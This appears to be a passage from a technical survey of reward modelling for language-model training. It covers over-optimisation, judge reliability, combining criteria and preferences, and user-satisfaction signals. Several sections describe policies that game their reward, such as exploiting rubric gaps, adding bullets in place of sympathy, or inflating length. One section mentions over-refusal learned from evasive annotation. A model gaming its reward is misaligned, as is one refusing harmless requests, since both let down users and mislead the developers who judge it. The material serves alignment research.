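The perfectly accurate model with small gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For roughly the first two passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward. Across all the models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the set included a model built to be accurate and slow. Variance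 and accuracy combined predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance is an advantage only early in training. When the researchers trained for longer, the true reward under imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In another experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own reward the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. Variance depends on which responses a policy tends to write, so the best reward model also differed between policies, which a single public ranking can't reflect.

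### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out reasons for their verdicts, and these reasons can reveal problems that accuracy doesn't measure. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list. The verdict counts as correct, but a policy trained with this reward model could learn to add bullets instead of sympathy.

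The researchers compared two generative reward models on pairs of responses from HelpSteer3. Qwen3-14B chose the right response in 74.1 per cent of pairs and RRM-32B in 74.7 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro compared the models' reasons with reference reasons. The reasons were wrong for 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's correct choices and 59 per cent of RRM-32B's. The researchers also used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

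Lai and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure, the fidelity score, which counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, the quality of the trained policies had a correlation of 0.95 with fidelity, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. Results were similar on two other benchmarks.

These correlations rest on only seven reward models, with accuracies between 72.9 and 76.3 per cent. RRM-32B accounts for much of the difference between the correlations. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide to the other six models, but it did not predict that RRM-32B would ruin the policy.

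Training a judge only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. Such training raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. When the researchers rewarded the judge only if its reasons also matched the reference, accuracy reached 76.3 per cent and the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons fell to 29.2 per cent. Policies averaged 53.9 on eight tests before training, 59.1 after training with the original judge, 59.4 with the verdict-only judge and 61.7 with the judge also trained on reasons. Most of the gain came from open-ended chat, while mathematics scores fell slightly.

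### Over-optimisation

Even a good scorer can make a model worse if training continues for too long. The reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls, which is called over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised against each proxy and tracked how the gold reward changed.

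The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

In both, α describes the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n reaches its maximum gain of 1.0 at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. At d = 3, or about 22,000 responses, the gain falls to 0.75. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

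Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold reward fell. More training data also helped, although reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues distinguish ordinary noise from failure on unfamiliar responses. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, selecting high scores partly selects lucky noise. Under simple assumptions, the share of any gain in the proxy that is real is

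$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If noise and quality vary equally, half the gain in proxy score is a gain in quality. Quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, so noise of this kind can't explain the downturn. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

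The problem also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

A model produced the gold reward in the 2022 experiments. The curves therefore measure how far a proxy departs from the model that supplied its labels, but they don't measure the gap between those labels and what people want. The policies were also small and based on GPT-3, so the fitted values of α and β don't apply to current models.

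### Rubrics and stronger judges

The same rise and fall appears when a current language model judges responses against a written rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical questions and tested on a different, harder set. Its gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

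Sometimes the judge misapplies the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that a training judge gave high marks on criteria even when the response left out the required information entirely. Three stronger models then scored the trained policies, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed it was met. The policies' scores from these models fell as the training reward rose.

A better judge would reduce such errors, but it can't make up for an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a strong judge, then had three leading language models compare it with the original model. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage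 more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual drift and irrelevant material, so the policy improved on what the rubric listed and got worse in other respects.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of failure because, late in training, the policy mostly writes responses that the judge scores highly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that what matters is how accurately the reward ranks the best responses.

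### Length and style

RM-Bench tests whether reward models are biased by style, as language-model judges are. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes it as measuring how well reward models detect subtle differences in meaning and resist stylistic bias. In RM-Bench's hard setting, the wrong response has the more attractive style.

Some reward models that do well on other tests fail here. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces published results in which Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 88.9 per cent in the easy setting and 42.1 per cent in the hard one, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The same model scored 75.3 on RewardBench 2, among the better results in that comparison.

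A scorer can avoid this weakness. The best version of Skywork's later 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.6 per cent in the easy setting and 93.5 per cent in the hard one, with less than a third as many parameters as the older model. Other models in the new series still had the weakness, and the smallest scored 54.8 per cent in the hard setting.

Correcting for length during training has been less successful. The 2024 study of DPO-type methods added a length penalty to the objective. The penalty changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A policy penalised for length can still raise its reward in other easy ways. The study also found that smaller policies relied more heavily on length.

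### Limiting over-optimisation

The usual precaution is the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner. At a given distance, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

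Early stopping can therefore achieve much the same thing, if the developer knows when to stop. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent and averaged 28.2 over steps 400 to 600. On science questions, it peaked at 67.5 per cent and averaged 50.4 over the same steps. Stopping at the peak would have avoided losses of about 3 and 17 points. These are upper limits, because finding the exact peak requires measuring the gold score throughout training. The training reward would not have shown when to stop, since it averaged 98.0 per cent on medical questions and 94.8 on science questions in the later steps.

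Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and use them to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their formula but did not measure it. If a developer divides a total distance d into k equal stages and refreshes the reward model before each one, the gold reward increases by

$$\beta\,d\,\ln k$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, moving a distance of 4 in one stage gives a gold reward of 2.61, while four stages of distance 1 give a total of 4.00. This assumes that every new reward model has the same α and β and that the distances can be summed across stages. The formula also fails for very short stages, so constantly refreshing the reward model would not bring unlimited gains. Refreshing helps with unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't remove the ordinary noise that α reflects.

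Developers can also combine several reward models in an ensemble and use their average or lowest score. Suppose three models give the dangerous answer C scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and give A 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75. The lowest score is 0.2 for C and 0.7 for A, so A ranks higher even though one model scored C above A. An ensemble fails if all three models make the same mistake, which is likely when they learn from the same data. In two 2024 papers cited by *HARVE* (2026), Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles help to reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. An ensemble may also speed up training, since at least one of its models is likely to give the policy's responses clearly different scores.

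*STAR-GRPO* (2026) limits how much the policy learns from scores that seem unreliable. It keeps a rubric judge's score as the reward but uses a separate reference signal to decide how much to trust it. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised the score from an independent judge from 0.271 to 0.317, while the training judge's score fell slightly, from 0.564 to 0.549. A developer who compared the two policies by their training reward would therefore have chosen the worse one. The gap between the two judges' scores shrank only from 0.294 to 0.232, so most of the inflated reward remained.

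## Combining several criteria and several people's preferences

A reward puts all the responses to a prompt in one order, but the judgements behind it usually give several. In the medicine example, ranking the answers by accuracy gives A, B, D, C, while ranking them by satisfaction gives C, B, A, D. Annotators' rankings can also differ in this way. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle, such as being helpful or avoiding toxic language, as a voter that compares responses by that principle alone. Combining criteria then becomes the same problem as combining people's preferences, which is to find a rule that turns many orders into one.

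Feedback can balance accuracy, ethical considerations and user satisfaction only if developers can measure each criterion, the measures share a scale, people would endorse some set of weights, and training preserves the balance those weights describe.

### Measuring helpfulness and harmlessness

A program can easily check some criteria, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or the length of a response. Safety and factual accuracy need a learned judge. The best reward model on RewardBench 2 judged safety more reliably than factual accuracy.

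Developers can lose a measurement they already have when they combine it with another in one reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show this with the public Anthropic data, in which half the comparisons record the more helpful response and half the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each model picked the more helpful response to an ordinary request.

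| Training data | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak (%) | Picks the more helpful response (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |

The helpfulness model often scored the harmful response higher because that response did what the user asked. The harmlessness model rarely did so, but it performed no better than chance on ordinary requests. Training a policy on its scores alone would not reward usefulness and might lead the policy to refuse harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal. Bai and colleagues, who collected the data at Anthropic in 2022, later reported that their annotators had often rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and that the trained model had become evasive.

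The model trained on both halves kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but still preferred the harmful response for a quarter of the jailbreaks. Its training data did not show which criterion each annotator had used. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context". Training a separate model for each criterion avoids this problem, but the developer then has to combine their scores.

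### Putting the measures on one scale

The usual method is a weighted sum. With r_k for the score on criterion k and w_k for its weight, the combined reward is

$$r=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_nr_n$$

The weights mean little unless the scores are on comparable scales. Suppose a developer keeps the original weights for the medicine example (0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for satisfaction), but the satisfaction scorer uses a scale of 0 to 10 while the others use 0 to 1. The totals become 1.99 for C, 1.79 for B, 1.72 for A and 0.72 for D, so the dangerous answer, C, now comes first.

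What matters in GRPO is how much each score varies among the responses to a prompt. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning musical scores into programs, points out that if a developer adds the rewards before normalising them, those with high variance can dominate whatever the weights say. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, normalise each reward within the group first and add the results afterwards:

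$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

A final step rescales the advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts. Multiplying every satisfaction mark by 10 then has no effect, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor.

The method also keeps some distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a policy writes responses in groups of two, and two checks each score a response 0 or 1. In one group, the first response fails both checks and the second passes one. In another group, the first again fails both, but the second passes both. GRPO gives the responses the same advantages in both groups, because it divides by a standard deviation that is twice as large in the second group. Normalising each check's scores separately makes the advantages twice as large in the second group.

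In another example from Liu and colleagues, two of three responses pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, their own method also gives zero advantages, although they write that it would give non-zero ones, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

In their first experiment, they trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward checked the format of the output and ranged from 0 to 1, while the other checked whether the calls were correct and ranged from −3 to 3. The results are averages over five runs.

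| Model and method | Average accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion, before training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

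GDPO did better on both criteria, though only slightly on the larger model. Without the division, the smaller model never learned the format.

As in ordinary GRPO, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise. If three responses have safety marks of 0.90 and a fourth has 0.89, the fourth receives the same normalised mark as if it had scored 0.10. A trivial difference in safety on one prompt then counts as much as a dangerous failure on another, and rescaling across the batch does not correct this.

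### Choosing the weights

Even when all criteria are scored on a common scale, changing their weights can reverse which answer ranks higher. With weights of 0.2 for accuracy, 0.1 for safety and 0.7 for satisfaction, the medicine example gives the following result.

| Response | Original weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | New weights (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| A: accurate and dry | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| B: accurate enough, warmer | 0.71 | 0.64 |
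| C: pleasing and wrong | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| D: a refusal | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The order changes from A, B, D, C to C, B, A, D. If accuracy and safety keep their original ratio of 5 to 3, A stays first until the weight on satisfaction reaches about 0.62, and C is first above 0.63. People who disagree about the weights may therefore agree on the top answer, but a developer whose weights are near such a boundary could change the top answer without noticing.

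A weighted sum of scores can never select some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose one response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third response always totals 0.45, but the larger weight is at least 0.5, so one of the other two always totals more. Many people would choose the third response because it is the only one that does not fail completely on either criterion. Ranking the responses by their lowest score would also put it first, since its lowest score is 0.45 and the others' is 0.

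A hard limit is another way to express a priority. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which it calls the cost. The policy maximises the first while keeping the average cost below a limit d:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

The developer sets the limit, and training enforces it by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight on harm. The policy maximises r − λc, and the program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

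In the medicine example, suppose r is satisfaction, the cost is 1 minus the safety mark, and d is 0.3. At λ = 0.6, B and C both have a value of 0.48 and A has 0.44. C is the best answer at a lower λ, and B is the best at a higher one. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy gives B 80 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent. Its average cost is exactly 0.3, and its average satisfaction is 0.66, compared with 0.60 for always giving B.

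The dangerous answer is still allowed because the limit applies to an average, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones. A limit on each response would exclude C entirely, but it needs a safety score that means the same thing on every prompt. A reward model trained only on comparisons does not provide such a score.

The right weights may also depend on the request. An answer about medicines needs to be accurate, while a birthday poem mostly needs to be enjoyable. ArmoRM, the reward model that stood in for human judgement in the variance experiments described earlier, rates a response on many attributes, and a small network sets their weights based on the prompt. The network learns those weights by fitting people's comparisons, so they reflect how annotators chose, which may differ from the weights the annotators would defend if asked.

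### What training does to the weights

Liu and colleagues tested whether a policy's behavior reflects the weights given to its rewards. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight for correctness at 1 and lowered the weight for length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A lower weight should make the policy more likely to exceed the limit on problems that require longer responses.

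With the length reward weighted at 0.75 or 0.5, the share of responses over the limit hardly changed. On AIME, it changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and by 1.3 and 0.6 with GDPO. Both methods produced clearly more long responses on AIME only when the weight was 0.25. Keeping responses short is much easier to learn than mathematics. In a run with a smaller model, the policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness at first declined.

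It worked better to give a response the length reward only if its answer was also correct.

| Training | AIME accuracy (%) | Over the length limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With separate rewards, both methods shortened answers but reduced accuracy. With the conditional reward, GDPO raised accuracy above its starting point, and most responses still met the length limit. The gain is less certain than it looks, because this AIME set has only 30 problems, and on the other four benchmarks the conditional reward changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. The conditional reward more clearly improved control over length. With it, lowering the length reward's weight steadily produced more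 long responses, as a developer would expect.

The same method would help in the medicine example. If satisfaction counts only when the safety mark is at least 0.8, C's score under the new weights falls from 0.70 to 0.07, while B stays at 0.64, A at 0.62 and D at 0.26.

Both rewards in this experiment came from checks that a program can run. With learned scorers, over-optimisation can disturb the balance further, because the policy will exploit whichever scorer fails first. When criteria differ in difficulty, the premise that training preserves the balance is therefore the weakest of the four, and a developer has to confirm it by measuring each criterion in the trained model.

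### Preferences that no score can represent

With several people, the trouble starts before anyone chooses weights. Suppose three users rank the responses X, Y and Z.

| User | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Each of the three users is consistent, but two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because X would have to score higher than itself. This is called the Condorcet paradox, after the eighteenth-century mathematician.

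A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the users' nine choices gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split in each comparison, when the real split is 67 to 33. Rules that break such a cycle, like the one in RRC, have to overrule one of the majorities.

The same cycle can arise among criteria, with accuracy, safety and satisfaction in place of the three users. A weighted sum avoids it by using the sizes of the scores as well as their order. This works only if the scores share a scale, which is harder to justify across people than across criteria, since one person's 7 out of 10 may not mean the same as another's.

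### How pooled comparisons count votes

Most preference data sets pool the choices of many annotators without telling the reward model who made them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then order the responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. With m responses, the Borda count of response a is

$$\mathrm{Borda}(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_b P(a\succ b)$$

P(a ≻ b) is the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer a to b. A response does well if annotators usually prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any score to any response.

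A count of this kind measures how many people prefer a response, but not how much it matters to them. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poor families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

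Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, and 20 per cent gain 10 because they could not otherwise afford college. Mentioning the grant then benefits the average user by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But 80 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted score for leaving it out is higher by ln 4, or 1.39. That gap would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000 units.

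More data would not correct this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons with hidden context. The two orders agree when disagreement is just random noise of the same kind for every response. That assumption may fairly describe annotators checking facts, but it fits poorly when a response matters greatly to one group and hardly at all to another.

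Numerical ratings do record how strongly people feel, and regression on them estimates the average rating. This approach requires people to use the scale in the same way, and it gives people with extreme views extra influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40 per cent rank them Y, X, Z. X beats Y in 60 per cent of comparisons and Z in all of them, so its Borda count is 1.6, while Y's is 1.4. If the minority pretends to rank them Y, Z, X, the count for X drops to 1.2 and Y wins, still with 1.4. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores then give Y a 58 per cent chance of beating X, even though 60 per cent of annotators prefer X.

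### When a unanimous preference loses

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that any reasonable rule should have. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) apply two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards reproduce that ranking.

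The misreporting example violates majority consistency. After the minority changes its votes, a majority agrees with the ranking X, Y, Z on every pair, but the fitted scores put Y first. Pareto optimality holds in such cases, as long as the model can give each response any score.

Real reward models have less freedom because they compute a score from features of the text. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that fitting it with the Bradley-Terry loss, the hinge loss, or any of a broad class of other losses can violate both axioms.

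Hollender and Kraiczy explain how this happens with an example that needs only one annotator. Here is a version with numbers. Three responses have two features each: P has (1, 0), Q has (0, 0) and R has (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator weights the features (0.5, 1), and so values P at 0.5, R at 0.05 and Q at 0. Suppose the reward model's weight vector can have a length of at most 1. The best fit is then about (1.00, 0.06), which gives P 1.00, Q 0 and R −0.09, so Q gets a higher reward than R even though the only annotator prefers R.

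Two of the three comparisons involve P, which differs greatly from the others on the first feature. Because length is limited, the fit uses almost all of it on that feature and gets the small difference between Q and R wrong. A real reward model may have no such limit, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect, because training penalizes large scores when people dispute the comparison. If the voters are principles, a response can therefore earn a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

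Hollender and Kraiczy prove that richer models can also violate Pareto optimality, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network of any fixed width with bounded parameters. Their proofs construct special cases, so they show that the usual loss doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality, but not how often large reward models violate it. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, linear scores satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions of the feature space evenly and differ by equal amounts. Developers could get closer to these conditions by choosing which responses to compare, although majority consistency can fail even then.

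Another remedy, from Ge and colleagues, replaces the loss with a voting rule. The rule counts how many other responses each response beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the response with the highest count among those that a linear score can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms, assuming that each annotator's ranking fits a linear score.

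Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. If three responses have a single feature with the values 0, 1 and 2, a linear score can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, so it can never put the middle one first. Adding 1.001 to the middle response's score puts it first, and the researchers look for the smallest set of such corrections that satisfies the axioms. Where majority preferences form a cycle, the researchers discard enough of them to break it but keep every unanimous preference.

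The corrections apply only to responses in the data, but a reward model has to score new ones. A second version also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, then uses only that part to score new responses. On a data set that records each annotator's choices, this version produced 16.12 per cent fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

### Doing without a single score

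Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, uses a preference model instead of a score. The model predicts which of two responses people would choose, and training looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, called a Nash equilibrium. For the cycle of X, Y and Z, this policy gives each response a third of the time. Against a policy that always answers X, it ties when it answers X, wins a third of the time when it answers Y, and wins two thirds of the time when it answers Z, for an average of 50 per cent.

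The equilibrium policy resolves cyclic preferences fairly but does little for users in the minority. If 60 per cent of users prefer X and 40 per cent prefer Y, the policy always answers X, so four samples from it are all X.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, propose offering each user k responses to choose from. They prove that the best guarantee for the share of users who prefer one of these to any single competing response is

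$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

That is 50 per cent for one response, 80 per cent for four and 90 per cent for nine. Repeated sampling from a Nash policy cannot guarantee meaningfully more than 50 per cent, no matter how many responses it draws.

Their training method is a game with k + 1 identical players, each of which submits one response and wins if the user likes it best. In equilibrium, each player wins 1/(k + 1) of the time by symmetry and cannot do better by changing its policy. If one player does change its policy, the other k together still win at least k/(k + 1) of the time. For k = 2 and the 60–40 split, the equilibrium policy answers X 80 per cent of the time and Y 20 per cent. Two responses sampled from it include a user's preferred response 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60 per cent for the Nash policy.

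In this small case, a policy that deliberately wrote two different responses would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because they suit existing training methods and can run in parallel. Either way, the guarantee concerns what users choose, so if one of the responses is C, the people who pick it may be pleased with it and still be harmed.

Distributional reward models keep a single policy but record disagreement. In one of the versions that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested, the reward model predicts an average μ and a spread σ for each response, and the probability that a beats b is

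$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement between people or criteria and would remain even with unlimited data. A developer can then rank responses by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 1st percentile of the distribution. Suppose C has an average of 0.6 and a spread of 0.5, because some annotators like it and others think it dangerous, while A has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1. The pessimistic estimates are −0.56 for C and 0.27 for A, so A ranks higher.

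On the pooled Anthropic data, this cut the share of jailbreaks for which the reward model preferred the harmful response.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response (%) | Picks the more helpful response (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Average and spread | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Average and spread, pessimistic | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Probabilities of separate score levels | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Probabilities of separate score levels, pessimistic | 13.4 | 66.2 |

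The improvement comes from pessimism, since the distributional models did worse than the standard one when the researchers used their averages. The method does not require labels for the criterion each annotator had in mind, so it is useful for data that lacks them. Where the labels exist, a harmlessness model does much better, with 3.7 per cent. Pessimism would also lower the score of information about the Pell Grant, because users disagree about it.

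### Rewards for individual users

A developer could avoid combining people's preferences by giving each user a separate reward. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests how well reward models can do this. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one response that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. The reward model has to pick the response that followed the list.

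The best result in any of the three areas was 75.9 per cent, from Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers also gave that model the user's list of criteria, it chose correctly 98 to 99 per cent of the time, so the difficulty lies in finding out what the criteria are. The 98 to 99 per cent figure is a somewhat generous upper bound, because the same model had written the responses from the same lists.

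The models scored around 70 per cent on the main test, better than guessing, even though it withheld the users' histories. Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes overlap with what most people want. Another reason may be that the rejected responses were slightly worse in general. Human raters gave them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones. The gap was far larger on personal criteria, where the rejected responses scored about 1.5 and the preferred ones about 4.9.

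Models designed for personalisation did no better. Five methods built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 49 and 68 per cent. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because some rely on several questions from each user and the researchers had to adapt them to a benchmark with only one. Adding user profiles helped in 12 of 15 cases, but with a smaller Llama model several methods got worse. Pasting a user's history into the prompt of a general reward model also lowered its accuracy. Training a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

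It is also unclear whether the benchmark identifies reward models that train better policies. Ma and colleagues used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning with a 500-million-parameter policy. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. They call these correlations strong, and they are higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models neither differs significantly from zero. The reward model with the lowest accuracy led to the second-best answers in both tests.

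Personalised rewards would settle disagreements about taste, such as how much detail an answer should contain, but not conflicts between what a user wants and what is safe for that user or fair to others. A developer who personalises the reward still needs a limit on harm that applies to everyone, and has to decide whose judgement to base it on.

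## User satisfaction as a feedback signal

Companies that run chatbots can collect signs of satisfaction from millions of users at almost no cost, whereas expert annotation is slow and expensive. These signs don't all measure the same thing, so an answer can do well on one and badly on another. In the medicine example, a user may be delighted by answer C, which says it is fine to stop the treatment, but regret following it a month later.

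### Four measures of satisfaction

| Measure | What it records | Data discussed below |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reaction | Whether the user liked the answer on reading it | Hearts in Meta AI, thumbs in ChatGPT, thanks and complaints during conversations |
| Rating after the task | How good the user thinks the help was | Scores from volunteers who had discussed a personal conflict with a language model |
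| Return visits | Whether the user comes back | Meta AI users who were still active in their second week |
| Judgement on reflection | Whether the user would endorse the answer with more thought or knowledge | None directly; the nearest is a survey of which posts Twitter users wanted to see |

Return visits are hard to interpret. People come back to a chatbot because it helped them, because it has become a habit, or because the first answer didn't solve their problem.

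### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, and they do this for about 0.1 per cent of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, uses this signal partly because it correlates with return visits. The paper compares people's reactions on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how much each person used the chatbot at first. When the share of responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8 per cent higher. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7 per cent lower odds. These correlations may not be causal, since people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

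The researchers trained a classifier with 8 billion parameters on one million responses, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. The label was 1 if the user had given the response a heart and 0 otherwise. They raised the share of hearts in the data to 10 per cent so that the classifier had enough positive examples. A label of 0 contains little information, because most people don't react even to answers they like.

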